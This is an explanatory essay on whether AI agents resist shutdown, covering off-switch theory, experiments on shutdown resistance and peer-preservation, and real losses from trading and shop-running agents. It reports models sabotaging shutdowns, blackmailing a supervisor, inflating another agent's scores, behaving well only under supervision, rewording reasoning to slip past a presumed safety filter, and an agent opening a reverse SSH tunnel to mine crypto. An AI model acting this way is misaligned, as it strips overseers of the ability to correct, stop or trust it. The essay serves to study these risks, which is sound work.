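If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone because she stops it only when it is about to do harm. If she decided by coin toss instead, waiting would be worth only 0.6, half the 1.2 the robot would get by acting at once, so it would do better not to wait.

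Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of waiting as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(U)\,U\right]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. They prove that Δ is never negative if she always decides correctly. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, for good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth

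$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 10-0.4\,e\times 12=6-10.8e$$

This is more than 1.2 only if e is below about 44%. Most supervisors should meet that limit, but it becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% |
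| 80% | 5.6 | 8.0 | 23% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The type of error the human makes also matters. Blocking good actions gives the robot a reason to bypass her, but approving everything does not, because waiting is then worth exactly as much as acting at once. In the first example, the robot would do better without her if she stopped every bad action but also more than 80% of the good ones.

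A robot should sometimes ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But an overconfident robot may ignore a competent adult too. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. The more actions it has to choose from, the more usefulness it would lose.

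The game also leaves out other ways of learning what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Later work has given the off-switch game a more rigorous mathematical analysis. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a robot that doesn't know the human's type. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot a message and finds that she has no incentive to lie. Both papers assume that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee in training.

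### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

An agent is corrigible if it lets its principal correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky asked how to make an agent that maximises a score corrigible. They wanted it to shut down on command, without trying to prevent or cause the command, and to work normally otherwise. Any agents it created should also shut down on command in this way.

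One method they studied is compensation. Suppose that whenever the operator switches off the patrol robot, it receives the points it would have earned in the rest of the patrol. If this happens after 40 steps, the robot gets 60 extra points, and its total is 100 no matter when it is switched off. Disabling the switch would leave it with 97, so it has no reason to.

The compensation has to be exact. If the robot got 70 points for the last 60 steps, it would gain by provoking the operator into switching it off. If it got too little, it might again gain by disabling the switch.

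Even with exact compensation, the robot has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch breaks and repairing it costs 1 point, the robot won't repair it, since that would leave it with 99 points instead of 100. For the same reason, it won't spend anything to build an off switch into another agent it creates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result of this work as indifference at best. Soares and his co-authors left open how to design an agent that actively helps its principal to keep control.

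The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under some plausible-looking conditions, more patient agents will give up more to influence their off switch, much as the patrol robot does at higher discount factors. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers 40 points to 37 if both runs last 40 steps, but has no preference between a run of 40 steps and a run of 100. He also wants the agent to be unwilling to give up anything to make one length more likely than another.

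If the patrol robot disables the switch, it scores 37 points instead of 40 in a 40-step run, and 97 instead of 100 in a 100-step run. It loses 3 points at every length, so it leaves the switch alone. It still has a reason to patrol well, because a higher score is better at any given length. Unlike compensation, this approach doesn't require the designer to calculate what the robot would have earned after a shutdown.

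However, the argument works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off in some way. Suppose a route behind steel shelving earns the robot an extra point at every length but also blocks the operator's radio signal. The robot prefers that route, and the operator can no longer switch it off.

It is also unclear whether training can reliably produce such preferences in capable agents. The first experiments used simple agents in small grid worlds, where researchers could check every choice.

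## Do today's agents resist being switched off?

Researchers can't check every choice a language model might make, so they give it a task, announce a shutdown and record what it does. Several models have interfered with the shutdown. When researchers retested three of them with a prompt that clearly put the shutdown ahead of the task, all three complied, which suggests they had mainly been trying to finish the task. Two findings from 2026 fit this explanation less well. Some models protected other models from deletion, and agents running on Claude Mythos 5 shut one another down.

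### A maths test with a shutdown notice

The largest experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies how AI systems could escape human control. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Each model had to request and solve a series of simple maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. To comply, the model had to make that request anyway and leave the task unfinished. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and carried on.

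Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. When placed in the user's message, the instruction cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Stating explicitly that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The strongest wording, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, was that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". With that wording, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials.

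The position of the instruction also mattered. A language model usually receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. This is inconvenient for companies, because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule that applies to every task.

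Some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to interfere. The highest rate Thorstad gives for tests with that instruction in the user's message is 72%, so the 97% probably comes from a test with the instruction in the system prompt. All the models named here date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

### The robot dog

In February 2026, Palisade Research moved the test to a physical machine. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog, seeing through its camera and sending it movement commands. The model's task was to patrol a room that contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing the button would shut the robot down at its next action.

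When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to show that the model resisted shutdown less often on the physical robot. If the true rate on the robot were also 52%, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases about one time in seven.

In simulation, an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it. The shutdown button worked through software that the model could reach, rather than through a switch wired to the battery, so the experiment tested only whether the model would leave that software alone.

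### Were the instructions unclear?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their behaviour, suspected a simpler cause than a wish to survive. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, it rebuilt the maths test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shutdown notice arrived with the third problem, before the model had submitted any answers, so complying meant losing its work.

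| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, but the shutdown has priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted any action other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini resisted in the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

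Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. Whenever the model had a warning and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. The version that gave the shutdown priority also worked on o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in more than 500 runs. Even with zero failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the team doesn't claim its wording would work in other settings.

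Palisade's strongest wording also gave the shutdown priority, yet Grok 4 resisted in 2% of trials. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompt. Part of the reason may be that DeepMind's prompt specified how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

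A smaller independent replication reached the same result. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, used Palisade's code to test o4-mini. The system prompt asked the model to allow a shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. After the participant switched to DeepMind's wording, the model never resisted in another 100 runs.

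DeepMind's explanation therefore works well for three models in one test, but the team didn't test Grok 4 or the robot dog. Some of the prompts also weren't very ambiguous. An instruction to allow a shutdown even if the task is unfinished makes clear that the shutdown takes priority, yet o4-mini didn't follow it in almost a quarter of Palisade's runs. Instructions seem to need emphasis as well as clarity.

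Thorstad goes further than DeepMind, arguing that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that most results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This argument is fair when instructions are in the user's message, but less convincing when they are in the system prompt, where o4-mini often resisted and models generally obeyed less.

### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

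In a study of what it called agentic misalignment, published in 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that some models blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors, even when explicitly told not to.

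Thorstad describes the best-known scenario. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Another scenario tested whether models would let someone die. The model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. An executive was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen, which triggered an automatic call for help. LawAI concludes in a commentary on the study that today's models have virtually no absolute limits on what they will do to protect themselves or their goals. An extreme scenario can show that a model lacks such a limit, but not how often the model would act this way at work.

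LawAI notes that a goal conflicting with the user's was enough to make the models misbehave, even without a threat to their existence. A drive to survive can't explain those cases, though a threat may have made the misbehavior worse in others.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind examined earlier results of this kind in March 2026 and traced them largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing. The team also found that companies hardly ever use such language in practice. This is reassuring for most deployments, but a trading firm that tells its agent to make money at all costs would recreate the test conditions.

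Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen agentic misalignment in real use of Claude. Rogelberg cites later evidence from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases in 180,000 transcripts of real use where an AI system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. That is about one case per 260 transcripts, but the count covers many kinds of misconduct and doesn't measure resistance to shutdown.

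Newer models have failed in different ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Blackmail isn't among these failures, perhaps because newer models have largely stopped doing it or because the researchers were looking for problems they hadn't already reported.

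### Protecting other models

In the maths test, the model's own shutdown prevented it from finishing its task. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models from six developers would protect a different model even when this went against their own tasks.

Each model worked for a fictional company, where it either evaluated another agent or managed the server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. In one scenario, the model had to grade 20 of the other agent's answers, which the researchers had chosen because they deserved to fail. No prompt included an instruction to protect anyone. The model learned about its past work with the other agent from a company file or a memory summary, which described their relationship as good,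 mixed or bad.

All eight models protected the other agent at least some of the time. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights to another server, and some behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to obstruct the operator openly by refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

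The researchers don't know why the models do this. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the university where Potter's team is based, stresses that "peer-preservation" is only a label for the behaviour, not a claim about consciousness or intent.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, ran each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times. It confirmed that models protect other agents and do so more after a good relationship. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash in its own unchanged setup, so the figure of 99.7% may no longer hold.

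The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI agent. This counts against loyalty among AI systems as the cause. It fits better with one of the explanations Potter's team suggests, that safety training has taught models too broad an idea of harm. Under either explanation, a company can't rely on the models' evaluations.

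DeepMind's explanation for the maths test doesn't apply to these results. Doing the task properly led to the shutdown, so finishing the task no longer conflicted with allowing the shutdown. Misunderstanding also seems an unlikely cause, at least for Kimi K2.5. According to the AI model that classified the transcripts, in 99% of those in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning contained both an acknowledgement of a conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead.

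Training may also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it. The replication measured misconduct in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, after each of three successive stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate of behaving well only under supervision rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, and the total hardly changed. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that the training had worked.

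### Agents that shut one another down

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes agents resisting shutdown in a situation that nobody had designed to test it. A reader quoted the passage in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a fault in the setup sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they had to share files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of the agents shut down those they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for instance by disguising themselves or launching decoys.

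Some of the agents wrongly assumed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down, and they changed their vocabulary to get past it. The agents weren't defying their principal, because it hadn't ordered any of these shutdowns, but if the filter had existed, they would have been evading one of Anthropic's own controls. Anthropic observed this only once, in what it calls a "slightly broken scaffold" (the scaffold is the software around the model), so the case doesn't show how common it is.

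ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a later Anthropic test. Three groups of Claude agents, told to convert the same system into different programming languages, attacked one another to gain control of the workspace. In both cases the other agents obstructed the task, which gives an agent focused only on that task enough reason to remove them.

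### A drive to survive or persistence at a task?

A drive to survive would give an agent a reason to resist shutdown even after its task is done, when an agent that only aims to finish the task has none. It should also make the agent resist harder when the shutdown is permanent. In DeepMind's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied when the request came after they had submitted their answers. Warning them that a newer model would replace them made no difference for any of the three.

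Potter's team also ran a more demanding test, which checked whether a model would disable its own shutdown when this did nothing for its assigned task. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro did so in 1% of trials when there was no other agent, but in 31% on average when there was one. The 1% suggests that this model has little drive to survive for its own sake. The increase is harder to explain, although some models reasoned that the other agent needed them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that without it, the other agent would "lose its partner".

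Evidence from real incidents also points towards persistence with the assigned task. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* examined cases in which Claude models took offensive action during security exercises that turned out to involve real systems. It found that the models kept working on the exercise they had been given, except in some cases when they tried to end the task themselves, which an agent that puts its own survival first would have had little reason to do.

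None of this rules out a mild preference for self-preservation. Google DeepMind says its results leave room for one, which the maths test is too noisy to measure. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and hints in a test can produce striking behaviour that reveals little about a model's motives. Gemini's reasoning shows how this can happen. Of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, a third of those without a warning included reasoning about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, as did 89% of the smaller number with a warning.

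People also disagree about what compliance proves. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one reader argued that a model may well infer that staying on would help it, and comply only because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. A clear instruction would then hide the tendency to avoid shutdown without removing it. A co-author replied that no general tendency was needed to explain the results, because the model had a task and a shutdown would have ended it. The reader answered that this kind of reasoning is exactly what people worry about, because it applies to almost any task.

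The difference matters less to the company operating an agent, because a robot that keeps patrolling to finish its round is just as hard to stop as one that is trying to survive. Emergency stops also tend to come in the middle of a task, which is when the models in these tests resisted, so their perfect compliance once a task is finished offers little reassurance. At a failure rate of 2%, a company that interrupts one agent a day would fail to stop it about seven times a year.

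The cause of the resistance affects what the operator should try first. Saying in the user's message that shutdown takes priority over the task is easy, and it greatly reduced resistance in the maths test. But DeepMind's team points out that nobody can be sure an instruction covers every situation an agent might meet, so the operator also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

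The cause matters more for forecasting how future agents will behave. Resistance that comes from unclear priorities may fade as models get better at following instructions, but a general tendency to protect whatever helps with a goal could cause resistance in situations that no instruction covers. The reader who disagreed with DeepMind expects such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

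Thorstad accepts that some future models will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. But he argues the evidence doesn't show that they would resist when carrying on would lead to a catastrophe. A model that cares about people would then have a strong reason to stop. Palisade's maths test couldn't detect whether a model would act on that reason, because continuing to solve problems harmed nobody.

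## What has gone wrong when agents handled real money?

Nobody has yet documented a large loss caused by an agent that schemed against its principal. Most recorded losses came from errors or from giving software authority over far more money than its task required. The two most expensive cases, in 2010 and 2012, involved trading programs that followed fixed rules.

A loss can start with the wrong goal, an incompetent agent, too much authority, or a weakness in the surrounding system. Most of the cases below involved more than one of these problems.

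### Before language models

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a fund manager began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

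That instruction created a feedback loop. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, its target for the next minute was to sell 900, and if 30,000 were traded, the target was 2,700, even if the extra trades were the same contracts being resold. By 2:45 there were hardly any buyers left. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

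At the low point of this "flash crash", the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. By common estimates, US shares briefly lost close to $1 trillion in value, though they regained most of it within half an hour. Some shares traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The selling program worked as intended. The problem was that its goal ignored price and many other programs stopped buying at the same time. Fake orders may also have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to spoofing in these futures, though researchers disagree about how much his orders mattered.

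Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost its money because of a simple mistake. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, its staff had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched on a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that customers' orders had been filled.

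In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm lost over $460 million. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading much earlier, but Knight had not connected one to these orders.

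### Shops run by agents

Language-model agents have so far mostly handled much smaller sums. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service, while people restocked the fridge.

Anthropic wrote afterwards that it wouldn't hire Claudius. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, the agent began offering metal cubes without researching prices and sold some at a loss. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

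Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when staff were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures made money in most weeks. But the agent was still easy to mislead. It was ready to accept a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

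That same month, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal reported on a kiosk that a version of the agent had run in the paper's newsroom. Journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. After Andon Labs added a second agent to supervise the first, a reporter used forged company documents to get the prices set to zero again. The kiosk ended up losing more than $1,000.

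Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines sold goods worth more than $14,000 in total, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" at which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying.

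Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000. Most of that money was probably never actually lost, because the agent asked the company for guidance and then cancelled the Happy Hour orders, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

Andon Labs had instructed the same agent to make money, but a customer asked it to put a trust score and a business score in every message. Andon Labs found that the agent seemed to prioritize these scores, which it could raise by being generous, over profit.

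These shops failed in almost the opposite way from the simulated ones in Vending-Bench, where agents lied to suppliers and withheld refunds. The agents running the real shops also made things up, but nearly always to please a customer. For example, one running on GPT-5 described in detail a purchasing tool that didn't exist. Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance or resist shutdown.

This isn't strong evidence that agents behave better with real customers. The shops ran on models from 2025, while the worst conduct in Vending-Bench came from models released in 2026. The customers were also unusual, since many tried to trick the agents every day for fun.

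### Lobstar Wilde's tip

Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot, sent away its holdings with no staff watching its transfers. An OpenAI employee had given it a cryptocurrency wallet on 20 February 2026, with about $50,000 to trade and, Finder reports, an instruction to "make no mistakes". Two days later, a stranger on X asked it for money to treat his uncle. In a post quoted by ForkLog, the bot wrote that it had tried to send "a beggar four dollars".

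The bot sent about 52 million units of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people trade mainly as a joke. The bot valued them at a quarter of a million dollars, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the bot had held about 5% of all the units in existence and there weren't enough buyers for that many. According to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, the recipient could sell only about $40,000 worth.

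There are two explanations of the error. Finance Magnates reports that the bot was trying to send 52,439 units and sent a thousand times as many. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes it to a crash that erased the bot's record of its balance. After restarting, the bot supposedly treated everything in its wallet as a recent purchase. The second explanation fits the amount better, because the bot sent its entire balance, and a misplaced decimal point would produce that amount only by coincidence.

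Both accounts come from cryptocurrency news sites, and the episode may not have been an accident. MEXC's *5 Things We Know About the AI Bot* (2026) notes that some users suspected a publicity stunt. The memecoin's price rose by nearly 190% afterwards.

If the loss was an accident, the bot's error caused it, but the loss was so large because the bot could send its whole balance in one irreversible transfer. A limit of $500 per transfer would have prevented nearly all of the loss, whether or not it was an accident.

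### Outside agents in bank accounts

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that major US banks were finding third-party AI agents in their customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, which most banks forbid. Unnamed sources also described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

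Morgan Stanley told Axios that it hadn't observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Axios' sources said the bank had begun to block outside agents. Both statements can be true, because a bank can block agents that customers have authorised without having seen any act on their own.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that most of the activity in the report seemed to involve agents that customers had authorised. He accepted that sharing a password might break a bank's terms but said the agents' actions were "in no way cyberattacks", according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. He also said full access to an account carried a different category of risk from read-only access.

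Mills largely agreed with Sacks about the ordinary cases. She told CBS News that the agents weren't hacking into accounts or emptying them and were mostly following instructions. As an example of an action the user hadn't approved, she described an agent that called a bank to complain without first asking the account holder. Like the gym assistant that removed a stranger from the waiting list, this agent may have been pursuing its user's wishes in a way the user wouldn't have chosen.

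The more worrying claim, that some agents acted beyond their instructions, is hard to check. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* attributes it to Axios, while Reuters separately confirmed only that banks were blocking agents. One bank executive told Axios that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent. A bank with that problem also can't reliably count the agents that exceed their instructions.

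Such attempts may be few. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. He called this "not many" and said it was because customers were not yet using agents that way (Hindustan Times, *Major US banks take steps after report*).

None of these reports describes an actual loss. The main weakness they reveal is that agents get more authority than they need. For example, a customer who wants help with her budget may give an agent her password, which also lets it move her money. Approved data-sharing services can give the agent read-only access instead. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, several banks have since changed their terms to treat whatever an agent does with a customer's login as the customer's own action.

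### An agent that mined cryptocurrency unasked

The real case that looks most like an agent gathering resources for itself happened during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes training a coding agent called ROME by reinforcement learning. During that training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by performing calculations for a network.

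The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations kept happening, so they compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started the relevant commands itself. Its tasks neither included mining nor required it.

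The agent also set up a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Firewalls usually block incoming connections but often restrict outgoing ones less. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network opens the connection, and someone outside can then use it to reach back in.

The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) goes further than the paper. The researchers reported a tunnel and the unauthorised use of graphics processors for mining. In their account of the incident, they did not mention a copy of the model leaving Alibaba's servers, a wallet or a sum of money. They listed the harms as diverted computing power, higher bills, and legal and reputational risk.

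It is also unclear why the agent did this. The paper calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools. But Omohundro argued that an agent gathers resources because they help it reach its goal, and ROME's mining took computing power away from its own training without helping it complete its tasks. The logs show that the agent ran the commands, but not what led it to run them. It might have been imitating something in its training data, for instance.

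Whatever the motive, the agent had more authority than its designers intended because its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to work in) let it reach outside. The team responded by creating new training tasks with hidden security traps and examples of how to complete them safely.

The researchers learned of the mining from the firewall, not from their measurements of the training, which is a reason for caution about the lack of documented losses from scheming. An agent that hid its actions well would be less likely to be documented than a bot that posted about its mistake on X. Companies also have little incentive to publish their losses. But a loss as large as Knight Capital's would be difficult to hide, and Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* found few stories so far of AI causing financial disaster.

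### How one fault spreads

The agents in these cases mostly harmed the people or companies they were acting for. In the flash crash, a single program's selling spread through the market. Many agents running on the same model could start a similar chain reaction by making the same mistake at once.

Suppose 100 agents each hold 1,000 shares in a company, priced at $100 a share. Each time an agent sells all its shares, the price falls by 10 cents. Twenty of the agents run on the same model, which misreads a harmless news story as a disaster. The other 80 don't make this mistake, but their owners have told them to sell if the price falls too far.

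| What happens | Agents that sell | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty agents misread the story | 20 | $98 |
| The price is down 2%, which triggers the limits of the next group | 30 | $95 |
| The price is down 5%, which triggers the limits of the rest | 50 | $90 |

The original mistake accounts for only $2 of the $10 fall. The owners' limits together caused the other $8, though each was a sensible precaution on its own. If the price then returns to $100, the agents have together lost about $500,000 to whoever bought their shares.

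The outcome depends heavily on how similar the agents are. If the twenty agents had run on twenty different models and only one had misread the story, the price would have dropped to $99.90 and no other agent would have sold. The selling would also have stopped at $98 if the second group's limit had been 3% instead of 2%.

The example leaves out other buyers, who would normally buy if they thought the shares were worth $100, and this would usually end the chain early. But in May 2010, many buyers withdrew for several minutes, and prices recovered only after they came back.

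Gong also includes the similarity of agents in a model of a whole market, but doesn't test the full model, so the paper explains the danger by reasoning without measuring it.

After Project Vend, Anthropic also warned of cascading effects if agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. Robinhood's standing instructions could make this more likely, because agents that all check the market in the morning may also trade at the same time.

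### Warnings and stress tests

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned that firms relying on a few similar models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. It also said a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. That would be specification gaming that affects a whole market, but no real case is known.

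The Committee returned to the subject in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions react to similar information or to one another. The Bank warned that these agents could amplify price swings and make it harder to raise cash.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has warned that agents can create risks faster than human overseers can catch them, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow*. US regulators have been asking banks how they limit, monitor and audit their agents, according to Reuters reporting cited in TVN24's *Banki mają nowy problem. AI loguje się na konta klientów*.

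These are warnings about what could happen. When AI-related shares fell sharply in July 2026, the Bank of England found that investors had made the fall worse by unwinding stretched positions and reducing their borrowing. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, which reports this finding, gives no indication that AI agents were responsible, so forced selling can evidently amplify a fall without them.

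A stress test would help show how much agents add to this. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. The Bank was still considering the idea in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had written a few weeks earlier that understanding and testing AI should come before regulating it.

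In November the Bank confirmed that it would include advanced AI in a test planned for 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes it as a test of operational resilience, which will examine how financial firms would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and disrupted services. That addresses AI-assisted attacks on banks. A test of correlated selling would instead have to examine what happens to prices when thousands of agents, all working normally, sell at the same time.

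## What is different when the agent moves a machine?

People have to catch a machine's worst mistakes before they happen, because they can't reverse a drone strike the way exchanges cancelled many of the trades made in the flash crash. Speed, unreliable sensors and lost radio links all make those mistakes harder to catch in time.

In July 2026 a Russian drone that apparently had no link to an operator killed three civilians in Ukraine. By all accounts it ran a small recognition program, not a general-purpose model of the kind that trades shares. Language models have directed an armed drone in a test, and researchers have tricked robots that run on language models into behaving dangerously. These machines made errors or did what people told them to do; of the machines discussed here, only a robot dog in an experiment resisted its operator.

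### Less time and worse information

A payment agent can wait while its principal reads a request, but a drone keeps moving. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes AI software for drones, describes a test drone that flies at about 20 metres per second (*From Detection to Autonomous Action*, 2026). Scaleout measured the first delay in this table, and the others are round numbers for comparison.

| What reacts | Delay | Distance flown in that time |
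|---|---|---|
| Small vision model on the drone | 0.03 seconds | 0.6 metres |
| Alert person with a stop button | 1 second | 20 metres |
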